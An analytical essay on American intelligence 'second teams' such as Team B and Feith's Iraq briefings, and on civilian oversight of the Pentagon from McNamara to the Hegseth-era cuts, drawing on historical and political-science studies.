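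By the mid-1970s critics thought the estimates were still too optimistic. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, wrote to President Gerald Ford in August 1975 to propose a "competitive analysis". William Colby, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, persuaded the board to first examine an estimate that was already under way. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and repeated its proposal in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed to it.

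"Team B" was three teams, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Two handled technical questions, one on Soviet air defences and the other on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, which became famous, dealt with Soviet objectives. All three could see the data available to the government's own analysts, the "A Team", who were writing that year's estimate.

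Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general, and its advisers included Wolfowitz and Paul Nitze, who had been Lyndon Johnson's secretary of the Navy. The panel's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states in its introduction that the members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

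The panel's question also favored a finding that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. The panel had to decide whether "a good case could be made" for that view, and ten able people who already held it were almost certain to find one. Nobody asked them whether their case was better than the official one.

### How the panel on objectives reasoned

Pipes's panel had twelve weeks. It mainly criticised the estimators for "mirror-imaging", the habit of expecting Soviet leaders to think like Americans. Most American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed Soviet leaders did too. The panel thought the estimators relied too heavily on what satellites and sensors could measure and neglected what Soviet officers wrote about fighting and winning a nuclear war. It also objected to judging each weapon separately, because several programmes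 that looked minor could add up to a serious threat.

The estimates of the 1960s justified these criticisms. But the panel went much further, concluding that the Soviet Union sought "global Soviet hegemony" and might expect to have enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

The panel's treatment of submarines shows how it handled missing evidence. American missile submarines were hard to find, and the Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect them other than by sound. The official estimate was that this work had little chance of success within ten years. No one had seen a working system. The panel found this absence "difficult to understand" after so much spending, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a system that American intelligence had missed.

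This is wrong because failing to find a system can't make it more likely to exist. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a system exists, and thinks American intelligence would have spotted one 70 per cent of the time. Finding nothing should lower the probability to about 23 per cent. If intelligence would have spotted it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability drops only to about 47 per cent. Heavy Soviet spending is a reason to start with higher odds, and poor surveillance is a reason to lower them only slightly when a search finds nothing.

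The panel made a better point in the same passage. It thought the estimate implied that the Soviets had no chance of success. It said the chance was "not zero" and called for scientists of "indisputable neutrality" to review the evidence. It would have been better to choose the panel's own members by the same standard.

### Forecasts and later counts

Some of the panel's forecasts could be checked against later evidence. The best known concerns the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, of which the panel expected "perhaps 500" by early 1984.

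| What the panel expected or feared in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 500 Backfires by early 1984 | 235 in 1984 |
| A new mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-16, with numbers concealed | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Conversion of medium-range SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It converted none |
| Detection of submarines without using sound | The threat never appeared |
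| No economic limit on strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Moscow had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

These outcomes come from Garthoff, who concludes that virtually all the panel's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. He is not neutral, because he worked on the arms-control talks that several panel members distrusted, but the bomber count does not depend on his opinion. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* gives the same figure and adds that the total was still just under 500 when production ended in 1993.

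Garthoff is probably too harsh when he says the panel greatly overestimated the Backfire bomber's range. The range mattered because a bomber that could reach the United States might count under an arms treaty. According to The Space Review, the panel made no range estimate of its own and only compared the existing ones. The CIA's was 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles and the Air Force's was 5,400. The true range was about 3,700. The panel argued that the dispute hardly mattered because every Backfire seen so far could refuel in the air.

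The panel also listed the evidence against its own view. The Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft, its Backfire crews flew short missions and rarely practised refuelling, and the bombers were stationed for attacks on Europe and China. The panel set this evidence aside, reasoning that because a smaller aircraft could cover many of the same European targets, the Backfires must also have another purpose. Later satellite photographs showed that the tanker fleet had not grown and that many Backfires were assigned to attack ships.

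Pipes's panel was partly right about Soviet motives. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that they had not thought the nuclear balance stable, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, so they didn't see deterrence quite as Americans did. But they explained the Soviet buildup differently from the panel, which had looked for ambition and given little weight to fear. Virtually all of them had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first.

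### What changed in the official estimate

The *New York Times* reported on the exercise on 26 December 1976, weeks before Jimmy Carter became president. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the press was wrong to claim Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". Garthoff also sees little direct effect. Some CIA wording became more cautious, and the intelligence chiefs of the armed services, above all the Air Force, dissented more boldly. He credits new evidence where later estimates moved towards Team B on particular weapons. By March 1980 the main text again described the two sides as roughly equal.

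In *Team B*, an article in *Commentary*, Pipes (1986) says that the CIA's analysts stopped mirror-imaging after the panel's review and that minority views, once confined to footnotes, prevailed. He also concedes that the panel mostly put into words what others already thought. That seems the better account of its influence, which was greater outside the agencies than inside them. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) finds that an influential group of experts and politicians shared the panel's view of Soviet aims, arguing that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike.

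### The Senate's review and Pipes's defence

The Senate committee approved of using outside experts and found some of Team B's criticisms valid. But it objected to how Team B's members were selected, which it thought had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue with "prestigious and articulate" opponents. It criticized Team B for spending much of its effort on old estimates instead of writing an alternative to the new one.

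Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to produce a bleaker estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that if the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been too low, it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop criticized the committee's review for declining to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, because he wrote that the quality of an estimate "depends, above all, upon its accuracy".

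Pipes makes the same complaint about the press and politicians, who he says asked about Team B's motives but never whether its main conclusion was true. He says that he chose the panel's members himself, with Bush's approval, and had never met anyone on the advisory board before. The committee says that board members took an active part in selection, though this may be truer of the other two panels. Pipes also questions the committee's fairness because a recently retired CIA employee drafted its report. He says the first draft contained slurs that were removed only after he, Nitze and Graham protested.

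If a CIA veteran did judge the CIA's critics, Pipes had a fair complaint, and others made the same complaint about his panel. Wallop's test is right in principle, but it was of little use in 1978, when nobody could yet check a forecast of bomber numbers for 1984. Team B did badly on the test once people could apply it.

### Did the technical panels do better?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought a second team helped. It called the technical exchanges "the most rewarding", with real give-and-take and a constructive contribution from the outsiders. One reason may be that specialists who disagree about a missile's guidance system still agree on what evidence would settle the question.

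Yet the panel on missile accuracy appears to have been wrong. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* says that Team B's assessment leaned towards the worst case and skewed later CIA estimates in the same direction. Accuracy mattered because only very accurate missiles could destroy American missiles in their concrete silos. Soviet archives later showed that American estimates had substantially overstated how accurate Soviet missiles were, and Podvig concludes that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike.

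The good discussion that the Senate committee praised may have made the official estimate worse. If the Arms Control Association is right, the narrow panel did more damage than the broad one, because the analysts resisted Pipes's sweeping claims about Soviet aims but accepted the narrow panel's number. A narrow question at least lets someone eventually find the error, though in this case no one did until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

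### The Pentagon's second look at Iraq and al-Qaeda

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's civilian head of policy, set up the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group. Its members, never more than a handful, reread existing intelligence for links among terrorist groups and the states that might support them. In January 2002 Wolfowitz pressed Feith for analysis of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

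Many accounts confuse this group with the Office of Special Plans, which also worked under Feith. That office was an enlarged Iraq desk, created in the autumn of 2002 within William Luti's Near East section to prepare policy for a possible war. Its vague name was meant to avoid advertising war plans while diplomacy continued, but it encouraged suspicion. The Defense Department's inspector general found that the office had done none of the intelligence work he was investigating.

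That work ended in a briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda, for which a few of Feith's staff, including people from the evaluation group, prepared slides in the summer of 2002. In June, the CIA's analysts had described the relationship as "murky", with contacts over many years but no firm evidence of an alliance. Feith's staff described it as "mature" and "symbiotic". They listed an April 2001 meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer as a known contact, although the intelligence agencies had not been able to confirm that it took place.

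Rumsfeld saw the briefing on 8 August, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, saw it on 15 August. Tenet arranged for the Pentagon staff who wrote it to meet his analysts on 20 August. The analysts offered to record the staff's disagreements as footnotes in a CIA paper, but the staff declined, saying they were not intelligence officers. On 16 September the staff gave the briefing at the White House to Stephen Hadley, then deputy national security adviser, and Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff.

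The White House version included a slide that Tenet had not seen. The slide criticised the agencies for demanding the kind of proof a court would want and for assuming that a secular dictator and religious extremists would not cooperate. It also said that when people are good at hiding, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". This is more careful than the 1976 submarine passage, because it claims only that finding nothing proves little. But two enemies who barely dealt with each other would leave as little evidence as two allies who hid their dealings well, so the slogan did not support the word "symbiotic".

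### The inspector general, the Senate and Feith

The inspector general's *Review of the Pre-Iraqi War Activities of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* (2007) found that Feith's office had broken no law and that its superiors had authorized its work. It still judged the work "inappropriate" because the office had given senior officials what amounted to intelligence assessments without clearly showing where they differed from the agencies' consensus.

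Feith replied in the *Washington Post* that month that his staff had been criticising intelligence, as policy officials should, not producing a rival version. He thought the CIA, not his staff, was defending a theory, because it discounted reports that did not fit its belief that secular Iraqis and Islamists would not cooperate. He found it absurd to call the work improper when the secretary and his deputy had wanted it and the CIA's director had been briefed on it.

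The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence gave him some support. It found that no analyst claimed to have changed a conclusion on terrorism under pressure, and that policymakers' probing questions had improved the CIA's work by sending analysts back to reports they had overlooked. But the committee's later findings contradicted his staff's conclusions. In 2006, after investigators had captured documents and questioned prisoners, it reported that Saddam Hussein had distrusted al-Qaeda and refused its requests for help, and that the Prague meeting probably never took place.

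Feith is right that officials may challenge the CIA, and the meeting of 20 August was close to what Eliot Cohen means by probing. But the White House briefing gave its own answer to the intelligence question when a slide listed a disputed meeting as a known contact. Hadley could not tell from the slide how the CIA's analysts had replied.

### Four conditions for a useful second team

The second team should see the same evidence as the first, because otherwise the leader can't tell whether the teams disagree about the facts or about what the facts mean. Both exercises met this condition, but sharing the files clearly wasn't enough.

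Pipes's panel and Feith's staff were both badly selected. The people who wanted a darker answer helped set up each inquiry, and the people they picked already leaned that way. Moynihan's defence of one-sided teams still has some force, because a committed opponent looks harder for flaws than a neutral reviewer does. But such a team helps only if the leader treats its findings as an advocate's case. Pipes's panel disclosed how it had been chosen, though that warning was easy to miss once its conclusions reached the newspapers. Feith's staff gave no such warning. A leader who wants an estimate rather than a case for one side should let someone with no stake in the answer choose the team, and should include people who disagree with one another.

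The second team should also make claims that others can check, preferably before the decision is made. In 1976 nobody could check whether Moscow sought "hegemony", but anyone with satellite photographs could check each year whether it was building tankers to refuel its Backfire bombers. The panel could have said in advance how many tankers would change its mind.

Finally, the regular analysts should be able to answer the second team in front of the person who will decide, and the agency should send its best people. The CIA sent junior analysts to face Pipes. In August 2002 its analysts answered Feith's staff, but they were absent when that staff briefed the White House in September.

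The search for Osama bin Laden is a fair test of these conditions, because most of those involved thought the second look was worthwhile. In the spring of 2011 the CIA believed he was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Michael Leiter, who ran the separate National Counterterrorism Center, had a small team of analysts new to the case review the evidence. According to Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012), the newcomers found no other explanation of the compound as convincing, but some put the chance that bin Laden was there as low as 40 per cent, while the CIA's lead analyst put it at 90 or more. Leiter reported this to Barack Obama on 28 April with the CIA's leaders in the room.

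The exercise met all four conditions. Leiter had no theory of his own to defend, the team saw the CIA's evidence, the CIA could reply, and a raid on 2 May settled the question. Bin Laden was there, so the second team had been further from the truth than the first. It was still useful, because Obama approved the raid knowing that fresh, sceptical readers thought it might fail, and he had planned for that. His question was also unusually easy to settle. A president who asks what a foreign government intends, or whether more troops will calm a city, may wait years to learn which team was right, and has to rely much more on how the team was picked and on hearing both sides argue.

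## How much must the civilians' own staff know?

A second team of analysts usually answers one question and then disbands. For everyday checking, a secretary of defense depends on a permanent civilian staff, because no secretary has time to read every war plan. Mara Karlin writes in a chapter on civilian oversight, which the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, that "oversight requires an organization, not an individual".

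The staff's policy branch had five assistant secretaries and 21 deputies in 2020, according to Risa Brooks and Alice Hunt Friend in CSIS's *Career Military Officers and Political Appointments*. Such officials can read a whole plan, including the annexes, compare it with earlier plans for the same country and notice if a course of action is missing. They can also put the secretary's questions to the officer who did the calculations. If someone had done that for Robert McNamara in February 1961, he might have learned that a "fair chance" of success at the Bay of Pigs meant 30 per cent.

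Judging an answer takes more knowledge than asking a good question. Anyone can ask why an invader would capture large stocks of petrol, but knowing how armies store petrol helps in judging the answer. Kathleen Hicks, a former senior Pentagon official whom Karlin quotes, says civilians need "enough knowledge that they can't be gamed", and enough for officers to trust them with the real facts. That trust is hard to earn. Another former official told Karlin that officers belong to a "magicians union" and won't criticise one another to civilians, even when a colleague is doing a bad job.

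### Systems Analysis and the missile count

McNamara built the best-known staff of this kind. In 1961 he made Charles Hitch, a RAND Corporation economist, the Pentagon's comptroller. Hitch brought in Alain Enthoven, a 30-year-old economist who had also worked at RAND. Before 1961 each armed service had largely planned its own forces within its share of the budget. Hitch grouped spending by purpose, so that McNamara could compare the Air Force's missiles with the Navy's missile submarines, and he projected the costs several years ahead. In 1965 Hitch and Enthoven's analysts became a separate Systems Analysis office under Enthoven.

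One question was how many Minuteman missiles, which were intercontinental nuclear missiles in underground silos, to buy. Some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand. The analysts started with the purpose of the force, which was to deter a Soviet attack by being able to devastate the Soviet Union even after a Soviet first strike. They then estimated how much damage each additional batch of warheads would do. Enthoven and his deputy K. Wayne Smith print a late version of the calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

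| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million (15% of the population) | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million (21%) | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million (30%) | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million (39%) | 77% |

The first 100 warheads would kill about 370,000 people each. The last 400 would kill about 55,000 each and destroy almost no more industry, because the large cities would already be gone. A planner also has to allow for missiles that are destroyed or fail. If half the missiles survived a Soviet strike and 80 per cent of those worked, delivering 200 warheads would take 500 missiles. Submarines and bombers could deliver some of the warheads too, so the case for thousands of Minuteman missiles was weak.

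McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen in 1964, a number that the calculation did not produce. Desmond Ball's history of the decision, *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), finds that he also needed a figure that Congress and the Air Force would accept. The analysis gave him grounds for refusing the larger requests, which would have been harder if he had only said that they felt excessive.

Enthoven's analysts also questioned the belief that 175 Soviet divisions made it hopeless to defend Western Europe without nuclear weapons. The US Army needed about a million men for 16 divisions, while the Soviet army had roughly twice as many men and supposedly eleven times as many divisions. The analysts found that Soviet divisions were smaller and that many were well under strength. Truman would have benefited from a similar analysis of Chinese divisions before he met MacArthur.

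Many officers hated the office. General Thomas White, the former Air Force head who had rightly doubted that Cubans would rise up against Castro, wrote in 1963 that he was apprehensive about the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defence intellectual. Enthoven is said to have told one general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." He was right that nobody had experience of such a war, but the remark was a poor way to get officers to share what they did know.

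The charge of overconfidence has some basis. The table could not show whether the prospect of losing a fifth of the population would deter Soviet leaders, or whether they would stop building at a similar level. They didn't stop, and by 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Critics also cite McNamara's insistence on one fighter aircraft, the TFX, for both the Air Force and the Navy. The Navy's version proved too heavy, and the Pentagon abandoned it in 1968. The shared aircraft was McNamara's decision more than the analysts', but it came from the same confidence that civilians could safely discount the services' objections.

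Enthoven's office is harder to blame for Vietnam, because it had little part in the decisions of 1965, when McNamara recommended sending the troops. In May 1967 Enthoven told McNamara that the enemy could limit its own losses by choosing when to fight. He calculated that even on the most optimistic assumptions, 200,000 more Americans would take ten years to wear the enemy down. Johnson had needed this kind of estimate in July 1965. McNamara's staff could have produced one, but he did not ask them in time.

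In 1969 Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's secretary of defense, returned the job of proposing forces to the services and had the analysts review their proposals. That seems a sensible correction, because it kept a civilian check on the services' numbers while giving officers less reason to feel that economists were designing their forces.

### Signs of a weaker staff

In 2018 the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan panel of former senior civilians and officers that Congress had set up, warned that civilian voices were "relatively muted" on central questions of defence policy. Earlier similar panels had not raised the issue. The commission objected in particular to letting officers decide how to divide forces among regions, because a choice between, say, Europe and Asia is political as well as military.

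Karlin reports that for years during Donald Trump's first administration, the secretary and senior civilians did not hold their formal reviews of war plans. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Joseph Dunford, changed the process so that civilians had fewer chances to see a plan while officers were still writing it. Mark Esper, who became secretary in 2019, said the following summer that the department was updating key war plans for the first time in years. Karlin blames Esper's predecessors, James Mattis and Patrick Shanahan, for neglecting their duty more than she blames Dunford for filling the gap.

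Vacancies made this worse. Donald Rumsfeld noted that about a quarter of the key senior civilian posts were empty during his tenure. Karlin also cites Eric Edelman, who ran the policy branch in Rumsfeld's later years and recalled that the whole Office of the Secretary of Defense was "held together by paper clips and band-aids and bubblegum", while the Joint Staff was large, capable and growing. In 2020, CSIS found that all but one of the policy branch's assistant secretaries were acting. Acting officials can still read a plan, but officers have less reason to answer them because they may soon leave.

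Friend's *Mightier Than the Sword* describes the long decline. Congress strengthened the secretary of defense and the civilian staff in 1949 and again in 1958. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and gave the civilians no new powers, because its supporters thought civilian control was already secure. The annual defense law for 2017 then ordered a 25 per cent cut in the department's senior career civilians and made the chairman responsible for the "strategic direction" of the armed forces.

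This evidence is biased because many of the witnesses once held the jobs they say have lost influence. Edelman also co-chaired the 2018 commission, so his recollection and its report are not independent. But the other co-chair was Gary Roughead, the Navy's former top officer, and Esper's remark about war plans supports the most serious claim.

### Is the staff already too big?

Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought the civilian staffs were part of the problem. In 2015 he began a review that attributed failures in Iraq and Afghanistan partly to top-heavy headquarters, and he asked whether their large staffs had improved civilian oversight.

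Iraq is one reason to take his question seriously. Rumsfeld's civilian staff readily challenged officers. The journalist Dana Priest wrote that if officers said the sun was up, the civilians raised the blind to check. Yet many of them never tested their own belief that the occupation would need few troops. A larger staff that shared this mistaken belief would only have defended it more thoroughly.

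Despite the complaint about the chairman's growing power, a secretary who relies on the Joint Staff is arguably exercising civilian control in the way the law allows. Congress chose to give the chairman a wider role, he has to follow the strategy that the secretary writes, and the secretary can take back any delegated authority. One retired general told Karlin that Dunford's approach made it easier to refuse regional commanders who all wanted more forces, and another senior officer had never heard a four-star general dismiss civilian control.

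This answers any suggestion that officers were seizing power, but it doesn't show that civilians were making the decisions. A secretary can take back an authority only if someone points out that officers are using it to settle a political question, and there may be nobody to do that if the civilians have stopped reviewing war plans.

McCain was right that numbers are not enough. Robert Gates, whose tenure several of Karlin's interviewees remember as the best period, told the civilian and military staffs that they were "one staff that supports me". In 1994 William Perry, a new secretary, and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman, told their feuding staffs that anyone who would not cooperate would have to leave. A former official recalls that relations changed within a week. The civilian staff's authority depends on the secretary's support, and officers quickly notice when he withdraws it.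 One officer told Karlin that he would not change course just because a deputy assistant secretary told him to.

### Retired generals in civilian posts

Civilian leaders can bring in military knowledge by appointing former officers. The law has restricted this since 1947, when Congress required ten years between an officer's active service and appointment as secretary of defense. Congress shortened the wait to seven years in 2008. Since December 2021, the law has required ten years for generals and admirals and seven for lower-ranking officers.

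Congress can vote to waive the rule. It did so for George Marshall in 1950 and not again until Trump chose Mattis, a Marine general who had retired in 2013. The Senate approved that waiver by 81 votes to 17 and the House by 268 to 151. Four years later Joe Biden chose Lloyd Austin, who had left the Army in 2016. Congress waived the rule again, by 69 to 27 in the Senate and 326 to 78 in the House.

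Some people who normally defended the rule supported Mattis. Friend recounts that Eliot Cohen told senators he hoped Mattis would be "a stabilizing and moderating force" on an untested president. Peter Feaver wrote that Mattis would "never become fully civilian" but endorsed him anyway. Cohen and others wanted no further exception for another seventy years. Biden argued that Austin had acted as a statesman when he oversaw the withdrawal from Iraq, but that did not explain why the department should be led by a recently retired general rather than a civilian.

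The argument for appointing retired officers to civilian posts is that they know what forces can do and have run large organisations. Their experience of writing padded estimates may also help them recognise one. CSIS sets out the case against them. Research has found that military experience affects people's views on using force and on oversight by Congress, and that retired officers in civilian posts often keep promoting their old service's interests. Their friendships and shared language can shut out civilian colleagues, as observers said happened under Mattis. They also fill posts that would have given civilians experience, which leaves fewer qualified civilians for later appointments.

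A military background does not always have these effects. Dwight Eisenhower, a retired general, did more than most presidents to strengthen the civilian secretary, and Karlin's own example of effective civilian oversight is Robert Work, a retired Marine officer who became deputy secretary. The waiting period seems justified for the top post because recent military loyalties are strongest there, and because officers may adjust their advice if they could later get a political job. In lower posts, a few former officers are probably useful as long as they work beside people who know Congress, allies and budgets.

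### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth became secretary of defense in January 2025 and set out to cut the department's civilian workforce by 5 to 8 per cent. Noury's *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the department lost about 78,000 civilian employees that year, or 10 per cent. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the department had no plan to study the effects. Libertad Digital's *El órgano de control de EEUU dice que el Pentágono redujo* (2026) reports that the Joint Staff was one of at least three organisations that did not give Congress a required explanation of their cuts. Officials there said nobody had told them how or when to do the analysis.

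These totals are weak evidence about oversight, because most Pentagon civilians do other work, such as repairing equipment or managing supplies. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, officials also reported some benefits from reorganisation as well as strained capacity. Two small offices provide better evidence.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks independently whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut in the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. A year later, auditors found that staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those removed had finished testing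 or ended for other reasons. The remaining staff told auditors that they were covering more weapons, often outside their own fields, and that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare.

Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year, and he has said he wants to accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops get them sooner. That is a legitimate choice for a civilian leader, but the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that he had still given no analysis to justify the reorganisation. The auditors identified a greater chance that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. They did not identify a case in which this had happened, though such a case would be harder to find with fewer testers.

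The Office of Net Assessment had a different job, comparing American forces with those of rivals decades ahead. On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, defends the office in CNAS (2025), crediting it with often contrarian work that anticipated China's military challenge by decades. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) calls the office "often secretive and sometimes opaque", which makes its value hard for outsiders to judge.

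Hegseth restored the office that October with less money and lower standing. In June 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) still listed Net Assessment among its key officials under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The office therefore seems to have survived but lost the direct line to the secretary that had made its contrarian work useful.

Hegseth has made cuts elsewhere, but his proposals for the civilian office that oversees special operations forces could give it a $45 million budget and 100 staff if Congress agrees (Meghann Myers, 2026, *The civilian office overseeing special operations forces could get $45 million budget*). Special operations are secret and politically risky, so this would strengthen oversight where it is especially needed.

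### Dismissals, and advice on Iran

Trump and Hegseth have also removed senior officers. On 21 February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, less than halfway through a four-year term. The same day Hegseth announced he was replacing the head of the Navy, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, along with the Air Force's second most senior officer and the top lawyers of three services. Presidents may dismiss generals, and Lincoln did so repeatedly in search of commanders who could win. But Trump and Hegseth cited no military failure when they announced the 2025 dismissals. Trump replaced Brown with Dan Caine, a retired three-star general who needed a presidential waiver because he had not held any of the posts the law normally requires.

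The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency also lost his job after an unwelcome assessment, as Newsmax's *Joint Chiefs Chair Warns of Prolonged Iran War* (2026) recounts. The agency had suggested that American strikes in 2025 set Iran's nuclear programme back by months, while Trump said they had "obliterated" it. No public evidence proves that the assessment was the reason for his removal, but other analysts could easily conclude that it was.

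Even so, Caine appears to have spoken frankly. In February 2026, while Trump was considering an attack on Iran, Caine reportedly told him that shortages of critical munitions and a lack of support from allies would add significant risk. Trump called the reports "100% incorrect" and said Caine thought a war would be "easily won". The Week's *Top general said to warn Trump of Iran attack risks* cites *New York Times* and *Washington Post* sources who said Caine had not told Trump a war would be easily won. The Joint Staff said only that Caine gives the president options and their risks in confidence.

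By August the United States was at war with Iran. Gulf News' *US General Caine warns Trump advisers airpower won't defeat Iran, seeks off-ramp* (2026) cites a CNN report that Caine thought escalation could backfire and that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's goals. Ynet's *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* (2026) includes dwindling munitions among the limits on Washington's options. If both sets of reports are accurate, Caine's February warning about munitions was sound. But the sources are anonymous, and people close to a general have a reason to put his doubts on record when a war goes badly.

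Trump had the right to reject the advice, but it is more worrying that so few people seem to have given it. According to Newsmax, Axios reported in February that Caine had been the only military leader briefing Trump in the preceding weeks, and that a small group including Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff was presenting options. By contrast, Kennedy heard all the Joint Chiefs in October 1962, and Bush had a staff that found three more brigades than the Joint Chiefs thought available. The public record does not show whether the Pentagon's civilians checked the munitions figures for Trump or asked what airpower could achieve by itself.

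Civilian and military expertise cannot easily replace each other. A president with no staff to test a general's frank warning may dismiss it as ordinary military caution. Even a capable staff may get careful, empty answers from officers who fear for their jobs. Losing some of both kinds of expertise is worse than the two losses added together, because each group normally catches the other's mistakes. The cuts and dismissals since 2025 make such mistakes more likely to go uncaught at the Pentagon, though nobody has yet traced a failed decision to them.

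## What do studies beyond the famous cases show?

Historians mostly study disastrous wars and crises that nearly became disasters, so the Bay of Pigs, Vietnam and Iraq are an unrepresentative sample of how civilians and officers deal with each other. Eliot Cohen's four leaders are also unrepresentative, since they all won. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing dozens of crises or surveying thousands of people. Their studies draw on larger samples but measure narrower things, such as who favoured force or how often an adviser expressed doubt.

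### Are officers keener on war than civilians?

In an early study, *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts compared what senior officers advised with what senior civilians wanted in American decisions about using force after 1945. The officers were on the whole no more aggressive than the civilians about whether to intervene, but once the United States was fighting, they usually wanted to use more force and to use it sooner. They had the most influence when they advised against force. Betts did not estimate the size of any effect, and another researcher might classify cases differently when the Joint Chiefs were divided.

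Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked people directly. Their book *Choosing Your Battles* (2004) draws on a survey of about 4,900 Americans in 1998 and 1999, which included officers picked for promotion, prominent civilians and the general public. One question asked for the highest number of American military deaths that would be acceptable in each of three missions. These are the average answers:

| Mission | Officers | Prominent civilians | General public |
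|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Taiwan against China | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |
| Stop Iraq getting weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |

A few very large answers can raise an average like this, and the respondents were not deciding whether to send troops to Congo. Still, officers and prominent civilians nearly agreed about Taiwan and were far apart on Iraq. Greater fear alone can't explain the officers' answers, which also reflected a political judgement about which missions were worth the casualties. A civilian who hears that a humanitarian operation would cause too many casualties should therefore ask how much of the objection is about the mission's purpose.

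Feaver and Gelpi also examined American disputes with other states from 1816 to 1992. When veterans held a larger share of seats in the cabinet and Congress, the United States started fewer disputes involving military threats or force, but used more force in the ones it started. Betts found a similar pattern among officers. But the share of veterans changes slowly and rises after big wars, when other factors may make a country reluctant to fight.

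### What soldiers and diplomats talk about

Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) examines the content of the advice presidents receive. Schub identified 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter presidency when a president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. He collected 5,404 statements by 176 people from declassified memos to the president and declassified records of meetings the president attended.

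He labelled 475 passages by hand as mainly military (such as the number and location of enemy forces) or mainly political (such as an enemy leader's support at home or willingness to keep fighting). A computer program learned which words went with each label and then scored the rest, from 0 for purely military to 1 for purely political. In tests it classified 88 per cent of passages correctly.

The average score was 0.55, and State Department officials scored at least 0.09 higher than other advisers in the same kind of crisis. Sometimes the gap was much wider. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, the Pentagon's advice averaged 0.35 and the State Department's 0.89. Pentagon officials compared air strikes with mining harbours, while diplomats discussed how the Soviets and North Koreans would react.

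Schub also counted words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". They made up 5.6 per cent of what State Department officials said and 5.0 per cent of what others said, a relative difference of 12 per cent. The margin of error was 11, so the true gap could be tiny. The difference between diplomats talking about politics and Pentagon advisers talking about military matters was larger, at 38 per cent, give or take 27. Schub thinks this is mostly because enemy politics are harder to observe than enemy forces, though he also finds some sign that diplomats are more hesitant whatever the subject. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, for example, Pentagon officials were sure that two American divisions or fewer could stabilise the country, while a senior diplomat said the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

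A president who hears a confident general and a hesitant diplomat could easily conclude that the general knows more, when the general may only be answering an easier question. The danger is greatest when advisers are just as confident about subjects outside their expertise. For example, when Truman asked General MacArthur at Wake Island what China's leaders would decide to do, MacArthur's answer was full of troop numbers.

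Schub also tested the old saying that officials' views depend on which department they work for. Pentagon civilians were more aggressive than diplomats in 30 per cent of the crises, diplomats were more aggressive in 25 per cent, and there was no real difference in nearly half. Schub left officers out of this comparison, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Betts.

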